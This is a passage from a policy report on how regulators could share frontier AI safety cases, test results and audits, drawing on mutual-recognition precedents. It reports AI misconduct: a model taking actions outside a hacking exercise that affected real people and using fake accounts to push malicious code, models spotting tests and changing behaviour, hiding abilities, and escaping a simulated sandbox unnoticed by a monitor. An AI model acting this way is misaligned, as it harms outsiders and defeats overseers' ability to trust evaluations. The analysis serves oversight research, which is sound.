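| Without safeguards, the model could give serious help with cyberattacks | Shared | Nothing |
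| The testers were as skilled and persistent as real attackers | Shared | Nothing |
| The company will revise the case after certain changes to the model | Shared | Nothing; the EU requires these conditions, and the company can state them everywhere |
| Few serious attempts get past the safeguards | Adjusted | The EU counts all attempts; California and Illinois count those in which the model works without meaningful human oversight |
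| Staff find and ban people who keep trying | Adjusted | How long the company may keep conversations |
| Attempts that get past the safeguards rarely cause severe harm | Adjusted | The EU uses the company's own risk tiers; the two states count only incidents above 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage |
| The remaining risk is acceptable | Local | The company justifies this to the AI Office in the EU; in the two states it applies the limit in its published framework |
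| The company followed its framework | Local | An outside auditor checks this in Illinois, but not in California |

The claims shared across jurisdictions account for most of the expense, because they rest on months of testing by skilled attackers. Lawyers can prepare the local claims in a few weeks. Cost alone is therefore a strong reason to use a common core.

A company is most likely to make mistakes with the adjusted claims, such as the claim about banning people. Suppose European privacy rules led the company to delete European users' conversations after 30 days instead of 90. A criminal in Ohio could then open an account through a server in Europe, spread the attempts over two months and never get banned. The Californian case, which assumed 90 days, would therefore be wrong as well. Attackers can pick the country with the weakest safeguards, so the company has to include any local change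 to a safeguard in the common core, not just in the local annex.

#### The same tests, pass and fail

All the numbers in this example are invented. The company's testers make 2,000 attempts to get serious help with a cyberattack, and six (0.3%) succeed.

Two regulators can reach different decisions from the same test report, even if both set a limit of 0.5%. Suppose six of 2,000 test attempts succeed, a rate of 0.3%. A regulator that requires the observed rate to be below 0.5% would accept the model. A regulator that requires 95% confidence that the true rate is below 0.5% would reject it, because the low count could be luck and the true rate could be as high as about 0.6%.

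No government in the example sets such a limit today, but a company can create the same problem by making different promises in its public framework and its European model report.

### Writing to the strictest rule

A company can sometimes avoid all this by meeting the strictest rule everywhere. If the testers made another 2,000 attempts and six more succeeded, the total would be 12 out of 4,000. The rate would still be 0.3%, but the company could now be 95% confident that the true rate was below 0.5%, so one larger test would satisfy both regulators.

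The argument carries over because the two rules differ only in how much proof they require. Suppose instead that Europe and the American states both require 95% confidence but count different attempts. In 3,000 of the 4,000 attempts, a tester guided the model step by step. In the other 1,000, the tester gave one instruction and let the model work alone. Ten of the guided attempts and two of the unguided ones succeeded.

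The European definition counts all attempts, and the model passes under it. The American definition counts only the unguided attempts. Their success rate is lower, at 0.2%, but with only 1,000 attempts the true rate could be above 0.6%, so the model fails. Passing on the average over all attempts doesn't guarantee much about a small group of them. Another 1,000 unguided attempts with two more successes would be enough to pass, but the company would have to realize that it needed to run them.

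Other rules can't be ranked by strictness, such as a fixed limit and a requirement that a new model be no worse than its predecessor. Suppose the company's previous model let 0.2% of attempts through and its new one lets through 0.3%. The new model passes a limit of 0.5% but fails the comparison. A competitor whose rate fell from 3% to 2% would pass the comparison but fail the limit.

British safety law adds another kind of rule. Feakins and colleagues describe its principle that risk must be "as low as reasonably practicable", so a company has to keep reducing a risk until further effort would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement. Under that rule, 0.3% could be unacceptable even if it met a fixed limit, because an extra filter might bring it down to 0.1% with little effort. The company would have to document the filters it had considered and why it had rejected them, and a case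 written for a fixed limit might not contain that evidence.

Rules on disclosure can conflict. The AI Office gets an almost complete model report, while California's documents are public. If the company followed the strictest rules on both content and publicity, it would publish a description of the 12 attempts that worked, which would help criminals. The state laws allow companies to remove such details, so it is sensible to file two versions of the same claim and record the differences.

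A company that wants to use one safety case should combine the governments' requirements rather than look for the strictest one. For each claim, it would list every government's definition and criterion and check the evidence against each. The result is longer than a filing for one government but much shorter than three separate safety cases.

### Does safety come in modules?

Many safety engineers would object to this whole approach because they regard safety as a property of a complete system in a particular setting. In their view, a module about a model alone cannot show that anything is safe.

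*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) makes this objection in detail. BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded. The paper argues that a general-purpose model cannot produce harm on its own. For example, a model that explains how to make a biological weapon becomes dangerous when someone has the hostile intent and resources to use the explanation. The paper also describes intensive care nurses, who should have a written prescription before they give a drug but sometimes start without one in an emergency. A flawless AI system that insisted on the prescription could delay treatment. Testing the model alone would not reveal this hazard, because it comes from the way people work on the ward.

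McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) report in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* that analysing parts out of context has been hard even for simple machines. Car makers have a procedure for it, but when one of the three researchers advised on an electric motor that could go in each wheel, on the rear axle, or in some other arrangement, covering every possible use was more complicated than analysing one actual car. A frontier model has far more possible uses than a motor.

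How much a change of jurisdiction affects the reuse of a safety case depends on the harm. McDermid and colleagues ask whether a self-driving car trained in France would misread German road signs. Crossing a border greatly changes the setting for that car, but it changes very little for cyber misuse, because the attacker, the model and the victim's computers can be in three different countries whichever regulator reads the case. A case about medical advice would be closer to the car example, because emergency numbers, available drugs and doctors' habits vary between countries.

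The BIG argument is compatible with a modular approach, since it is itself built from four modules, which cover ethics, the whole system, models trained for a specific purpose and general-purpose models. Habli and colleagues call capability assurance "essential" because some behaviours, such as hiding abilities during tests, are worrying in any setting. They want developers to show with high confidence that models don't behave this way, and also to assess safety once the setting is known.

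The common core of the safety case can contain claims about what the model does, such as "the model does not hide its hacking ability in tests". The claim that the model is safe belongs instead in the full case for each setting.

Feakins and colleagues criticize AI safety cases for relying on tests of finished models. They also object to splitting a case into parts, such as a separate "pretraining safety case", because decisions at one stage of development affect the others. And they oppose a proposal to turn successful safety arguments into fixed standards. Safety cases came into use because companies needed room to argue from their own circumstances, and a core that several governments had approved would be awkward to change.

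Another question is who decides what counts as a hazard. If a model pursued a goal that its developers didn't intend, a company that had built its whole safety case around American law might not treat this as a hazardous event until the damage reached billions of dollars, and might ignore the flaw until then. It would do better to organise the core of the case around hazards and put the legal thresholds in the annexes.

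The trick emails in the blackout case also support the critics. If separate teams had written the modules on learning the attack and carrying it out, neither team would have had a reason to look for the emails.

Defenders of modular cases have some good answers to their critics. McGeorge and Glomsrud designed their contracts to handle concerns that depend on each other, such as safety, security and performance. With a contract, a team has to write down assumptions that might go unstated in a single long document. The critics also divide their cases. The example from Feakins and colleagues has separate branches for deceptive models and for weapons, each covering development, deployment and the period after release. These branches sit under one top goal, as they can in a modular case.

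The guarantee is the weak point in the defence. An engineer can guarantee an axle counter because people designed it part by part and know how it fails. The guarantee for a language model's safeguards is based mainly on testing them against the attacks that testers happened to try. A new kind of attack may invalidate that guarantee in every jurisdiction at once, even if every assumption in the contract still holds.

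The Irish rail regulator's rule addresses the other weakness, the gap between modules. If each government required a complete case for its own setting, with the common core as a reference, somebody at the company would have to write and sign the argument that joins the modules, and a reviewer would have to read it. This would add some work, but the largest savings in work would remain because nobody would have to repeat the 4,000 attempts.

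## Whether test results carry over between evaluators

The company avoids repeating its 4,000 attempts only if a second regulator can rely on somebody else's count. Trusting the testers isn't enough, because two careful teams can get very different numbers from the same model. The score depends on the software around the model, the testers' effort and how they count. A regulator can correct some of these differences with arithmetic, but others require running the test again.

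### Seven conditions behind a score

| Condition | What the test report should state | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The exact version, and whether it came before release | Further training changes what a model can do and what it refuses |
| Safeguards | Which filters, monitors and refusals were on | With safeguards off, a test measures the model; with them on, it measures what users can get |
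| Tools and prompting | Instructions, memory, software and internet access | A model that can keep notes or run code often gets further |
| Effort | Attempts, hours, money and the testers' skill | A low score may only mean that the testers gave up early |
| Language | Languages used, and who checked the translations | Safeguards may be weaker in some languages |
| Scoring | What counts as success, who decides, and how refusals and crashes count | The same runs can produce several different percentages |
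| Stopping rule | When the testers planned to stop | Testers who can stop whenever they like can stop at a flattering moment |

Two of these conditions mattered in a hacking exercise that AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 in July 2026. The model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the model ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its public models. In nine of 43 runs, it took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations. That is worrying evidence about the model, but a regulator can't infer from it how often a public version with safeguards would do the same. AISI no longer turns on internet access by default, so even its later results aren't directly comparable with these.

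The stopping rule is easy to overlook. If a safeguard fails in 1% of attempts, testers have a 13% chance of seeing no failures in a batch of 200. If they blame a glitch whenever a batch contains failures, start again, and report only the first batch without any, the chance of a perfect report within five batches rises to 51%, even though every number in it would be true.

### One model at 70% and 100%

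ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games in which a model must work out the rules and the goal for itself. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with one setup and 70.3% with another. In the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The adapted setup also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories.

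The choice of setup can change which model looks stronger. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 81.2% on the standard setup, well above GPT-6.2 Astra's standard score but below Astra's adapted score. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 49.8% on the standard setup and 97.5% with an adapter.

A regulator can't convert one score into the other by adding 30 points, because the gap between the two setups changes with the model's reasoning effort. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for an earlier model at several effort levels. On the standard setup, raising the effort from medium to maximum lifted the score from 38.6% to 62.7%. With the adapter, the score at those levels stayed between 98.4% and 99.9%. A conversion that worked at one level would therefore fail at another.

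Developers can misjudge their own models this way. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI describes being puzzled by GPT-5.6 Sol's low scores. In one game, no frontier model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels after OpenAI changed two settings.

GPT-6.2 Astra's score with the standard setup is better for comparing it with other companies' models, since each model gets the same help. But a safety case based on a model being too weak to cause harm should use the higher of the two scores, because a criminal would use whatever setup worked best. ARC-AGI-3 tests planning and memory, which a long cyberattack also requires, though it doesn't measure anything dangerous. In the blackout case, a second regulator should ask whether the chatbot could remember anything between steps in its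 200 failed attempts. If it couldn't, those failures are weak evidence about a version with memory.

### Safety institutes test together

Government institutes have tried to find out how well they can share tests. The American and British institutes jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in October 2024, and OpenAI's o1 two months later. On public hacking challenges, the American team found that Sonnet solved 32.5%, slightly less than the 35% solved by its best comparison model. The British team, which also had private challenges, found that Sonnet solved 36% of those at apprentice level, against 29% for its own best comparison model. A regulator would have ranked Sonnet either first or just behind the leader, depending on which team's result it used. The two results could both be correct, because the teams used different challenges.

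An international network of AI safety institutes has run the same tests across countries. The United States, Britain and Singapore led the first trial, on one model, in November 2024 (SG AISI, *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, 2024). A second exercise, in February 2025, looked at how well models follow safety rules in different languages (Australian Department of Industry, *Improving international testing of foundation AI models*, 2025).

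The third exercise, on AI agents, is the most informative about disagreement. Eight countries and the European Commission took part (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026, *International Joint Testing Exercise*). One strand covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Singapore ran two models through 156 tasks in each of nine languages, using simulated tools to avoid real harm. Two other models judged the results, and people from the participating institutes labelled them separately. Britain led the other strand, on cybersecurity. The EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests (European Commission, 2025, *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network*), so a regulator with power over frontier developers has already helped produce shared evidence.

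The larger model passed 46% of the fraud and leakage tasks on average, ranging from about 33% to 57% depending on the language. The smaller one averaged 23%. These pass rates measure more than safety, because a model could fail a harmless task by refusing it or by being unable to use the tools. In English, about 30% of harmless tasks ended in such execution failures. A model that used the tools badly could therefore get the same score as a dangerous one, and a regulator that relied on the 46% without the scoring rules wouldn't know which kind it had.

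One AI judge disagreed with the human graders in 15% to 36% of cases, depending on the language, and the other in 23% to 41%. In one task, the agent had to move money from stolen accounts to a personal one, and the judges classified the request as harmless. In other tasks, the agent started on a malicious request, then paused to ask a question. The human graders counted that as a failure because the agent had partly complied, while some judges counted it as a pass because the agent hadn't finished. The judges were usually more lenient than the human graders, but both were stricter for Mandarin Chinese, so a regulator can't correct the scores by subtracting a standard amount for leniency.

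Human annotators also disagreed with each other. They weren't sure whether unblocking a website is always unsafe, or whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without removing the patient's name. Some forced every case into pass or fail, while others marked more cases as impossible to judge. Better training would fix this difference in marking, but not the uncertainty about what an agent may do. Privacy laws differ, and two governments could reasonably give different answers about the doctor.

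Translation caused subtler errors. If translators changed a person's name in a task but not in the tool that looked the person up, the tool could fail, and the model would look worse in that language for reasons unrelated to safety. The 156 tasks, each run once, were also too few to support fine comparisons, since a gap of two percentage points is about three tasks.

The Korean team varied the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, from 0 to 1 and found no significant difference. Findings like this shorten the list of conditions that a second regulator has to check, though the team tested only one model this way. The original prompt for the judges asked them to work out whether each task was malicious, which the organisers already knew, so the French team wrote a simpler one.

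Seah and colleagues treat the exercise as research on testing methods rather than as a verdict on the models. It suggests that institutes can share a protocol if they agree on how to handle ambiguous cases before the tests begin. Neither the exercise nor the May 2026 agreement between the British and Australian institutes commits any institute to act on another's results. AISI describes the agreement as covering good evaluation practice and shared research findings.

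### When a model suspects a test

Even a perfectly documented test can mislead if the model notices the test and behaves differently as a result. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) presented evidence that people are losing some of their means of overseeing AI agents. In 96% of runs of one test, a pre-release Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news account of the findings. Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading its thoughts.

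A model that considers whether it is being tested may not have changed its behaviour as a result. Anthropic's own audit of Mythos 5.2 looked inside the model for signs that suspicion of a test had shaped a choice. It found them in 43% of transcripts, up from 32% for Claude Opus 5 (cheema, 2026, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*). The 96% and the 43% describe the same model but measure different things, so even test awareness is hard to compare between evaluators. cheema also objects that Anthropic says almost nothing about whether the suspicion made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

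Evaluators can also disagree about why test results improved. After the Mythos 5 incident, AISI and Anthropic both found that newer models behaved better in similar tests. They disagreed about whether the improvement came from better training or from the models' awareness of being tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). A regulator that reused the improved score would need to know which explanation was right, because only better training would protect people outside the test.

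If the AI Office, California and Illinois all relied on one test in which a model behaved well but may have detected that it was being tested, all three would have the same reason to doubt the result. Three separate tests might not help much, since the model could detect all of them.

A regulator can rely on another evaluator's bad results more readily than on its good ones. A model may behave well only because it is being tested, but a model that attacks somebody has shown that it will attack in at least some circumstances. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recommends that evaluators treat such behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. In simulated versions of the incident, Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but gave invalid grounds for believing so. It also often attacked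 in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people.

The same asymmetry applies to tests of ability. Because a model can hide a skill but can't fake one, a high score on a hacking test is more trustworthy than a low one. But a safety case relies mostly on low scores for dangerous abilities and on good behaviour in tests, and test awareness makes both less trustworthy.

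More realistic tests help for a while. AISI built a test environment that simulates a coding agent's work inside an AI company, and models in it considered much less often that they might be in a test. But in later work that included Claude Mythos Preview, AISI found that every model it tested could reliably distinguish its scenarios from real use when prompted. The models might not have noticed without a prompt, but a regulator still shouldn't assume that a test realistic enough for last year's model will be realistic enough for the next one.

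Evidence from real use avoids part of the problem, because a model that suspects it is being tested during real use is wrong. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* argues that tests before release are still necessary but that control should depend more on gradual release and live monitoring. However, monitoring will become harder as models need to write down less of their reasoning, because evaluators will have fewer chances to see suspicion in it. 凤凰网科技 reports that GPT-6 Astra can solve, without writing down any working, competition problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The previous limit was about six minutes.

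### A public list of testing choices

In another part of AISI's December work, models tried to escape a simulated sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what they can reach. A monitor watched their actions but couldn't read their reasoning. Mythos 5.2 escaped the weakest sandbox without setting off an alarm in 45% of its attempts. That figure excludes the runs in which the model refused, which were 64% of the total.

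OpenAI treated refusals very differently when it measured what GPT-6 Astra could do. As Martino Lena points out, it counted them as successes, on the assumption that the model was able to do the task and unwilling to. Both rules are defensible, but they give very different numbers. If 64 out of 100 runs in the weakest sandbox were refusals, the model made 36 attempts and escaped unnoticed in about 16:

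| How the refusals count | Unnoticed escapes |
|---|---|
| As failures to escape | 16% |
| Left out, as AISI did | 45% |
| As successes, as OpenAI did in its own tests | 80% |

The first figure is useful to a regulator that wants to know how often the model escapes, and the last to one that fears someone will train the model to stop refusing. A law that set a limit of 50% without specifying how to count refusals would let the developer choose whether the model passed.

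Martino Lena wants developers to make choices like this public. She argues that they present value judgments as technical methods, so outsiders don't realise there is anything to dispute. Her other examples are OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra after its reasoning had become harder to monitor, and Anthropic's refusal to give AISI early access to Mythos 5.1. She proposes that the AI Office maintain a public taxonomy of the points in a model's life where such judgments are unavoidable. Developers would place each of their decisions in the taxonomy and explain the principle behind it. The Office wouldn't prescribe the decisions, but it could compare companies, find the outliers and challenge them.

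The taxonomy would make results easier to compare, but only some of them would carry over between evaluators. It would work best for scoring, because once a developer reports its refusals separately, any regulator can quickly recalculate the percentage under its own rule. For other choices, such as the setup in ARC-AGI-3, disclosure only warns the regulator that there is a problem. Test awareness isn't a choice that a developer can declare, but the developer could declare how it looked for awareness and what it did with suspicious runs.

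The proposal should also cover government institutes and private testers, not just developers. AISI's decision to leave out refusals was the same kind of judgment, and a regulator using AISI's result needs to know about it just as much. The list would be more useful if all three groups filled in the same one and attached the raw counts.

Even with disclosure, the second regulator would have to trust that the report was accurate. Laboratories in other industries can often rely on common methods to check this, but AI evaluators have few that everyone accepts. The second regulator could instead rerun a small part of the test at little expense. If it repeated 200 of the 4,000 attempts, it couldn't confirm a success rate of 0.3%, because it would expect only zero or one success. But if its own tools or prompts raised the true rate to 5%, it would expect about ten successes and would know not to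 rely on the original result.

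## Agreements to accept foreign tests, audits and certificates

Repeating 200 attempts is an easy safeguard, but governments in other industries often rely on foreign results without repeating the work. They accept tests of phones, inspections of medicine factories, toxicity studies of pesticides and security evaluations of firewalls. These arrangements have worked best between governments that had similar rules and agreed on how to test. Frontier AI has few similar rules and little agreement on testing, although the three American state laws resemble each other.

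### The agreement of 1998

In the *Agreement on Mutual Recognition* (1998), the European Community and the United States agreed to accept each other's assessments in six sectors: telecoms equipment, electromagnetic compatibility (whether a device interferes with others), electrical safety, recreational boats, medical devices and the manufacture of medicines. Neither side changed its rules. An American laboratory could test a modem against European rules, and European authorities would accept the result. This is narrower than the way EU countries treat driving licences, because they accept licences issued under each other's rules.

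Each side vouched for its own laboratories. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) nominates them. The other side had 60 days to accept a laboratory or contest its competence with documented evidence. After that, the nominating side had to audit the laboratory regularly.

Governments could withdraw trust in a laboratory more easily than they could grant it. A government that doubted a laboratory had to explain why in writing, and the laboratory could reply. The case then went to joint committees, the last of which could decide only unanimously. If the committees had not decided after about 20 days, the doubting side could have the laboratory suspended. Older results stayed valid unless a regulator had a reason, such as safety, to reject them, and either side could still pull a dangerous product off its market even if it was certified. AI regulators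 would also need a rule for older results, because a flaw in a laboratory's hacking tests could affect every model it had tested.

*The contribution of mutual recognition to international regulatory co-operation* (Correia de Brito, Kauffmann and Pelkmans, 2016) reports that only the annexes on telecoms and electromagnetic compatibility have lasted. Both began operating in December 2000, when telecoms companies were already relying more and more on international standards. The boats annex worked until 2006. It covered only safety, and by then the EU had added noise and emissions requirements.

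The annex on electrical safety was never put into practice because the EU and the US regulated it so differently. The EU lets manufacturers of ordinary electrical goods declare for themselves that their products comply. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) requires a recognised laboratory to test goods used at work. OSHA rejected some of the laboratories that EU countries nominated because their applications were incomplete or not in English. It also insisted on inspecting laboratories itself, although the annex left that to European authorities.

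OSHA later rejected a European request to accept manufacturers' own declarations, according to Safety+Health's *OSHA decides against using EU's electrical safety system*. The European industry association Orgalim (2023) reported that only three of the roughly 160 European bodies that assess machinery for the EU were also OSHA-recognised laboratories, and that no US-based laboratory held both statuses.

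Medicines and medical devices were harder still. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had three years to decide whether the EU's system for inspecting medicine factories was equivalent to its own, and it wanted to examine the laws and practices of all 15 member states. It complained that it hadn't received enough money for the extra work, but Canada evaluated the same countries in less time. The devices annex was defunct by 2003, and the medicines annex was unused.

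The parts of the EU-US mutual recognition agreement that worked covered only about a fifth of the trade negotiators had hoped to help. Pelkmans and de Brito conclude in *Transatlantic MRAs* (2015) that domestic regulators have to be satisfied, during the negotiations and afterwards, that nobody will weaken their protections. In 2004 the European Commission decided that new agreements of this kind weren't worth pursuing unless the two sides first aligned their rules. That same year the EU and the United States easily agreed on marine equipment, because both already followed the International Maritime Organization's rules.

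### How the medicines annex came back

The FDA and the EU revived the medicines annex by taking longer over the work that the 1998 agreement had expected them to do in three years. FDA's *U.S.-EU Mutual Recognition Agreement Frequently Asked Questions and Answers* (2023) describes the steps. In 2012 Congress allowed the agency to share certain trade secrets about factories with foreign governments that could protect the information. In 2014 the EU invited FDA staff to observe its internal audits, which use 78 indicators to assess national inspectorates. The FDA then assessed each inspectorate separately, reading sample inspection reports, training records and conflict-of-interest policies.

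The amended annex took effect in November 2017 with a first group of countries. The FDA recognised the last member state, Slovakia, in July 2019. Assessing all 28 member states took five years, according to Agence Europe's *Mutual Recognition Agreement on pharmaceutical inspections finalised*. Recognition can also be partial. For human medicines, the FDA accepts Slovak inspections only of factories that make nothing but chemically synthesised ingredients for drugs taken by mouth, according to its *European Union (EU) Mutual Recognition Agreement*.

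Each side accepts the other's inspection reports but makes its own decisions. If inspectors find a dirty production line, an EU authority might issue a statement that keeps the factory's products off the European market, while the FDA might send a warning letter, which doesn't block sales. Both keep the right to inspect any factory themselves. Before the revival, they sometimes inspected the same factory in the same year, even if it had a good record. EMA's *Questions & Answers on the impact of Mutual Recognition Agreement* (2026) explains that European importers also no longer have to retest American-made medicines if the required checks have been done in the United States. The FDA finished assessing the EU's authorities for veterinary medicines in May 2026, 28 years after the original agreement. The agreement still doesn't cover human vaccines.

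AI regulators could copy the method on a smaller scale. The AI Office could watch AISI run a hacking test, read AISI's records, and then decide to rely on its hacking tests but not its biology tests. The joint testing exercises are a start, because institutes that have marked the same transcripts know something about how the others work. But regulators also need legal permission to exchange confidential information. The FDA could not share factory reports freely until Congress passed a law allowing it, and it is still unclear whether the federal framework of 2026 lets American companies share unreleased models with foreign governments.

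### Checking the checkers

A government can rely on accreditation instead of examining every foreign laboratory itself. A national accreditation body assesses the laboratory, and accreditation bodies from other countries assess that body. Regional groups sit above the national bodies and are evaluated every four years, according to *International recognition* by IAAC, the regional group for the Americas.

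Two organisations used to run the worldwide system. The International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation (ILAC) covered testing, calibration and inspection, and the International Accreditation Forum (IAF) covered certification. Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated (2026) replaced both on 1 January 2026 and has a single recognition arrangement. Existing accreditations remain valid. ENAC, Spain's accreditation body, counts 156 accreditation bodies among the first members.

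Member accreditation bodies accept that a laboratory accredited in another member's country is as competent as one accredited at home. An accreditation body can suspend a laboratory that no longer meets the standard, and the other members can suspend the accreditation body. Governments don't have to accept anything under this system, but many use it anyway. NIST, for example, uses private accreditation bodies to help decide which telecoms laboratories to nominate.

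Accreditation covers particular kinds of test, which is a problem for AI. An accreditor could check that an AI laboratory recorded its setup, kept its raw counts and decided in advance when to stop. These checks would rule out restarting a test until a perfect batch appears. But no accepted standard specifies whether a refusal counts as a failure to escape a sandbox, so two accredited laboratories could still report 16% and 80% for the same runs.

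### Sharing data on chemicals

The OECD's Mutual Acceptance of Data system avoids most arguments about what is safe. If a laboratory tests a chemical using the OECD's Test Guidelines and its principles of Good Laboratory Practice, other participating countries must accept the data. The guidelines specify how to run the test, and the principles cover staff, equipment and records, so that an inspector can later reconstruct what happened.

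National inspectors check the laboratories, and teams from other countries periodically check the inspectors. If inspectors find serious failings, they inform the other countries, which can reject the affected studies. Six countries outside the OECD, including India and Brazil, also take part fully.

Governments still judge the risk for themselves, so a regulator can accept all the data in a study and still ban the product. The EU withdrew approval for the weedkiller atrazine in 2004 because of concerns about groundwater, while American farmers went on using it.

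OECD's *Saving Costs in Chemicals Management* estimates that its chemical safety programme saves governments and industry a net €309 million a year. Most of that comes from pesticides, and the method is simple. Companies launch about 11 new pesticides a year, and the tests for each cost about €21.5 million, or €236.5 million in total. They sell a new pesticide in 3.5 regions of the world on average. Based on a survey of industry, the OECD assumes that without the system, companies would have to repeat 35% of the tests in each region after the first:

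2.5 further regions × 35% × €236.5 million = €207 million

The OECD does similar sums for other chemicals, adds a few million for shared paperwork, and subtracts about €8 million for meetings and staff.

The 35% is the weakest number, because nobody can observe what would happen without the system and the companies surveyed benefit from it. The OECD thinks 35% is conservative, since regulators would probably reject more data if every country had its own test methods. If the true share were 10%, the saving on pesticides would fall to €59 million, which is still about seven times what the whole programme costs.

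By the same formula, sharing frontier AI tests saves nothing if no government would otherwise demand its own, and none of the three American states demands its own tests today. Sharing would save money if California adopted the independent testing that its advisers recommend and other governments followed. A developer facing four governments, each of which would otherwise reject 35% of foreign evidence, would then save roughly the cost of one full round of testing.

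Data sharing suits AI better than full recognition because governments don't have to agree on what is acceptable. But they do need to agree on test methods that last. This is harder for AI than for toxicology, where testers can use the same guideline for years because rats change very little. AI models change quickly, and they may behave better when they suspect they are being tested.

### Why the Common Criteria countries accept less

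The Common Criteria are an international standard for evaluating the security of products such as firewalls and smart cards. A licensed laboratory evaluates the product, and a national certification body reviews the laboratory's work and issues a certificate. The standard defines seven levels of assurance, from the lowest, where evaluators mostly check that the product works as described, to the highest, where the developer has to prove parts of the design mathematically.

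A Common Criteria assurance level shows how thoroughly evaluators checked a product, but not which requirements they checked it against. Windows 2000 received a level 4 certificate in 2002 against requirements that assumed its users weren't hostile. A buyer who saw only the level might have thought it could withstand determined hackers.

Under an arrangement that began in 1998, members accepted each other's certificates up to level 4. In 2014 they cut this to level 2 for most products. Evaluations at higher levels were slow and expensive, and they depended more on the evaluators' judgement, so it was hard to tell whether a level 4 evaluation in one country matched one in another. Members still accept certificates up to level 4 if the laboratory followed detailed requirements that experts from several countries had written for that type of product. A smaller group of European countries kept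 accepting higher levels from each other, especially for smart cards, because they had agreed on how evaluators should attack the cards during testing.

The certification bodies also assess each other periodically. If one falls short, the other members can stop accepting its new certificates. Any member can also refuse a certificate for national security reasons.

This is a discouraging precedent for reusing the most valuable AI evidence. In the cyber-misuse case, the 4,000 attempts by skilled attackers depended heavily on the testers' ingenuity, as evaluations at the higher Common Criteria levels do. Regulators might more easily accept each other's results on a fixed set of known attacks and do the more inventive testing themselves. They could accept more of each other's results as they agreed on how to attack particular kinds of safeguards, as the Europeans did with smart cards.

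### One audit, five regulators

The Medical Device Single Audit Program goes furthest towards one piece of work that several regulators use. Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States run it together. A private auditing organisation visits a manufacturer and checks it against ISO 13485, the international standard for quality management of medical devices, as well as each country's own requirements. The audit report is therefore a common core with five local annexes. Each regulator then uses it differently:

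| Country | What the regulator does with the audit |
|---|---|
| Canada | Requires it before licensing any device above the lowest risk class |
| United States | Accepts it in place of routine inspections, but still inspects when it suspects a problem |
| Brazil | Can use it instead of its own inspection when certifying a factory |
| Japan | Can use it to replace or reduce an inspection |
| Australia | Counts it as evidence when deciding whether to allow a device |

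The regulators assess the auditing organisations together and can withdraw recognition from them. Auditors grade each failing on a common scale from 1 to 5, so a regulator in Tokyo can tell how serious a problem in Ohio is without reading the whole file. Auditors who find fraud or a threat to public health must alert the regulators within five working days instead of waiting for the final report. AI auditors could easily adopt the common scale and the five-day alert.

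The programme doesn't decide whether a device is safe, so a company with a perfect audit still has to convince each regulator that its pacemaker works.

### What frontier AI has so far

Most of these arrangements depended on a shared standard, stable test methods, competent assessors and reasonably similar rules. The medicines annex also depended on a law about trade secrets.

The laws of California, New York and Illinois are similar enough that the three states could probably accept each other's audits easily. But developers set their own limits, so an auditor in any of the three states can only check whether a developer has kept its own promises.

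European standards bodies have been writing standards for the AI Act, mainly for "high-risk" uses such as hiring and credit scoring rather than for frontier models. The standards were due in April 2025 but ran late. A draft on quality management went out for public comment that October. Until there is a European standard for frontier models, developers can use the Code of Practice to show that they comply with the Act.

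Competent assessors are scarce outside a few countries. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) compares how ready 24 countries are to govern frontier AI, using public information up to August 2026. Most have relatively well-prepared institutions and organisation but are weaker in technical evaluation, verification and compliance. Fewer than 30% have fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. Countries without their own evaluators would benefit most from accepting foreign tests, but they are also the least equipped to spot bad ones.

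*Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) proposes that standards bodies make "Certification and Assurance" the "Unifying Layer" that connects different systems of rules. Its plan for governments schedules early standardisation for the first 18 months, verification systems for months 24 to 48, and cross-border integration for months 36 to 60. If governments had started when the plan came out in November 2025, they would reach the cross-border stage in late 2028 at the earliest.

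It is sensible to build trust before signing an agreement. The EU and the United States signed theirs in 1998 and hoped to build trust within three years, but for medicines it took two decades. Three years still looks optimistic for AI, because AI regulators lack the kind of shared standard that the FDA and its European counterparts had for clean factories.

### Certifying a company or its model

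The certificate AI companies can most easily get today is for ISO/IEC 42001, a standard published in December 2023. It covers how an organisation manages AI, including who is responsible and how it assesses risks, audits itself and fixes problems. A companion standard from 2025, ISO/IEC 42006, sets requirements for the certifiers. Anthropic announced its certificate in January 2025.

Such a certificate provides very little information about any particular model, and a certified company can still release a dangerous one. The company chooses which of the standard's controls apply to it, though it must justify any it leaves out, and it sets its own criteria for acceptable risk. In the blackout example, an auditor could approve the company's whole procedure for assessing risks without noticing the trick emails.

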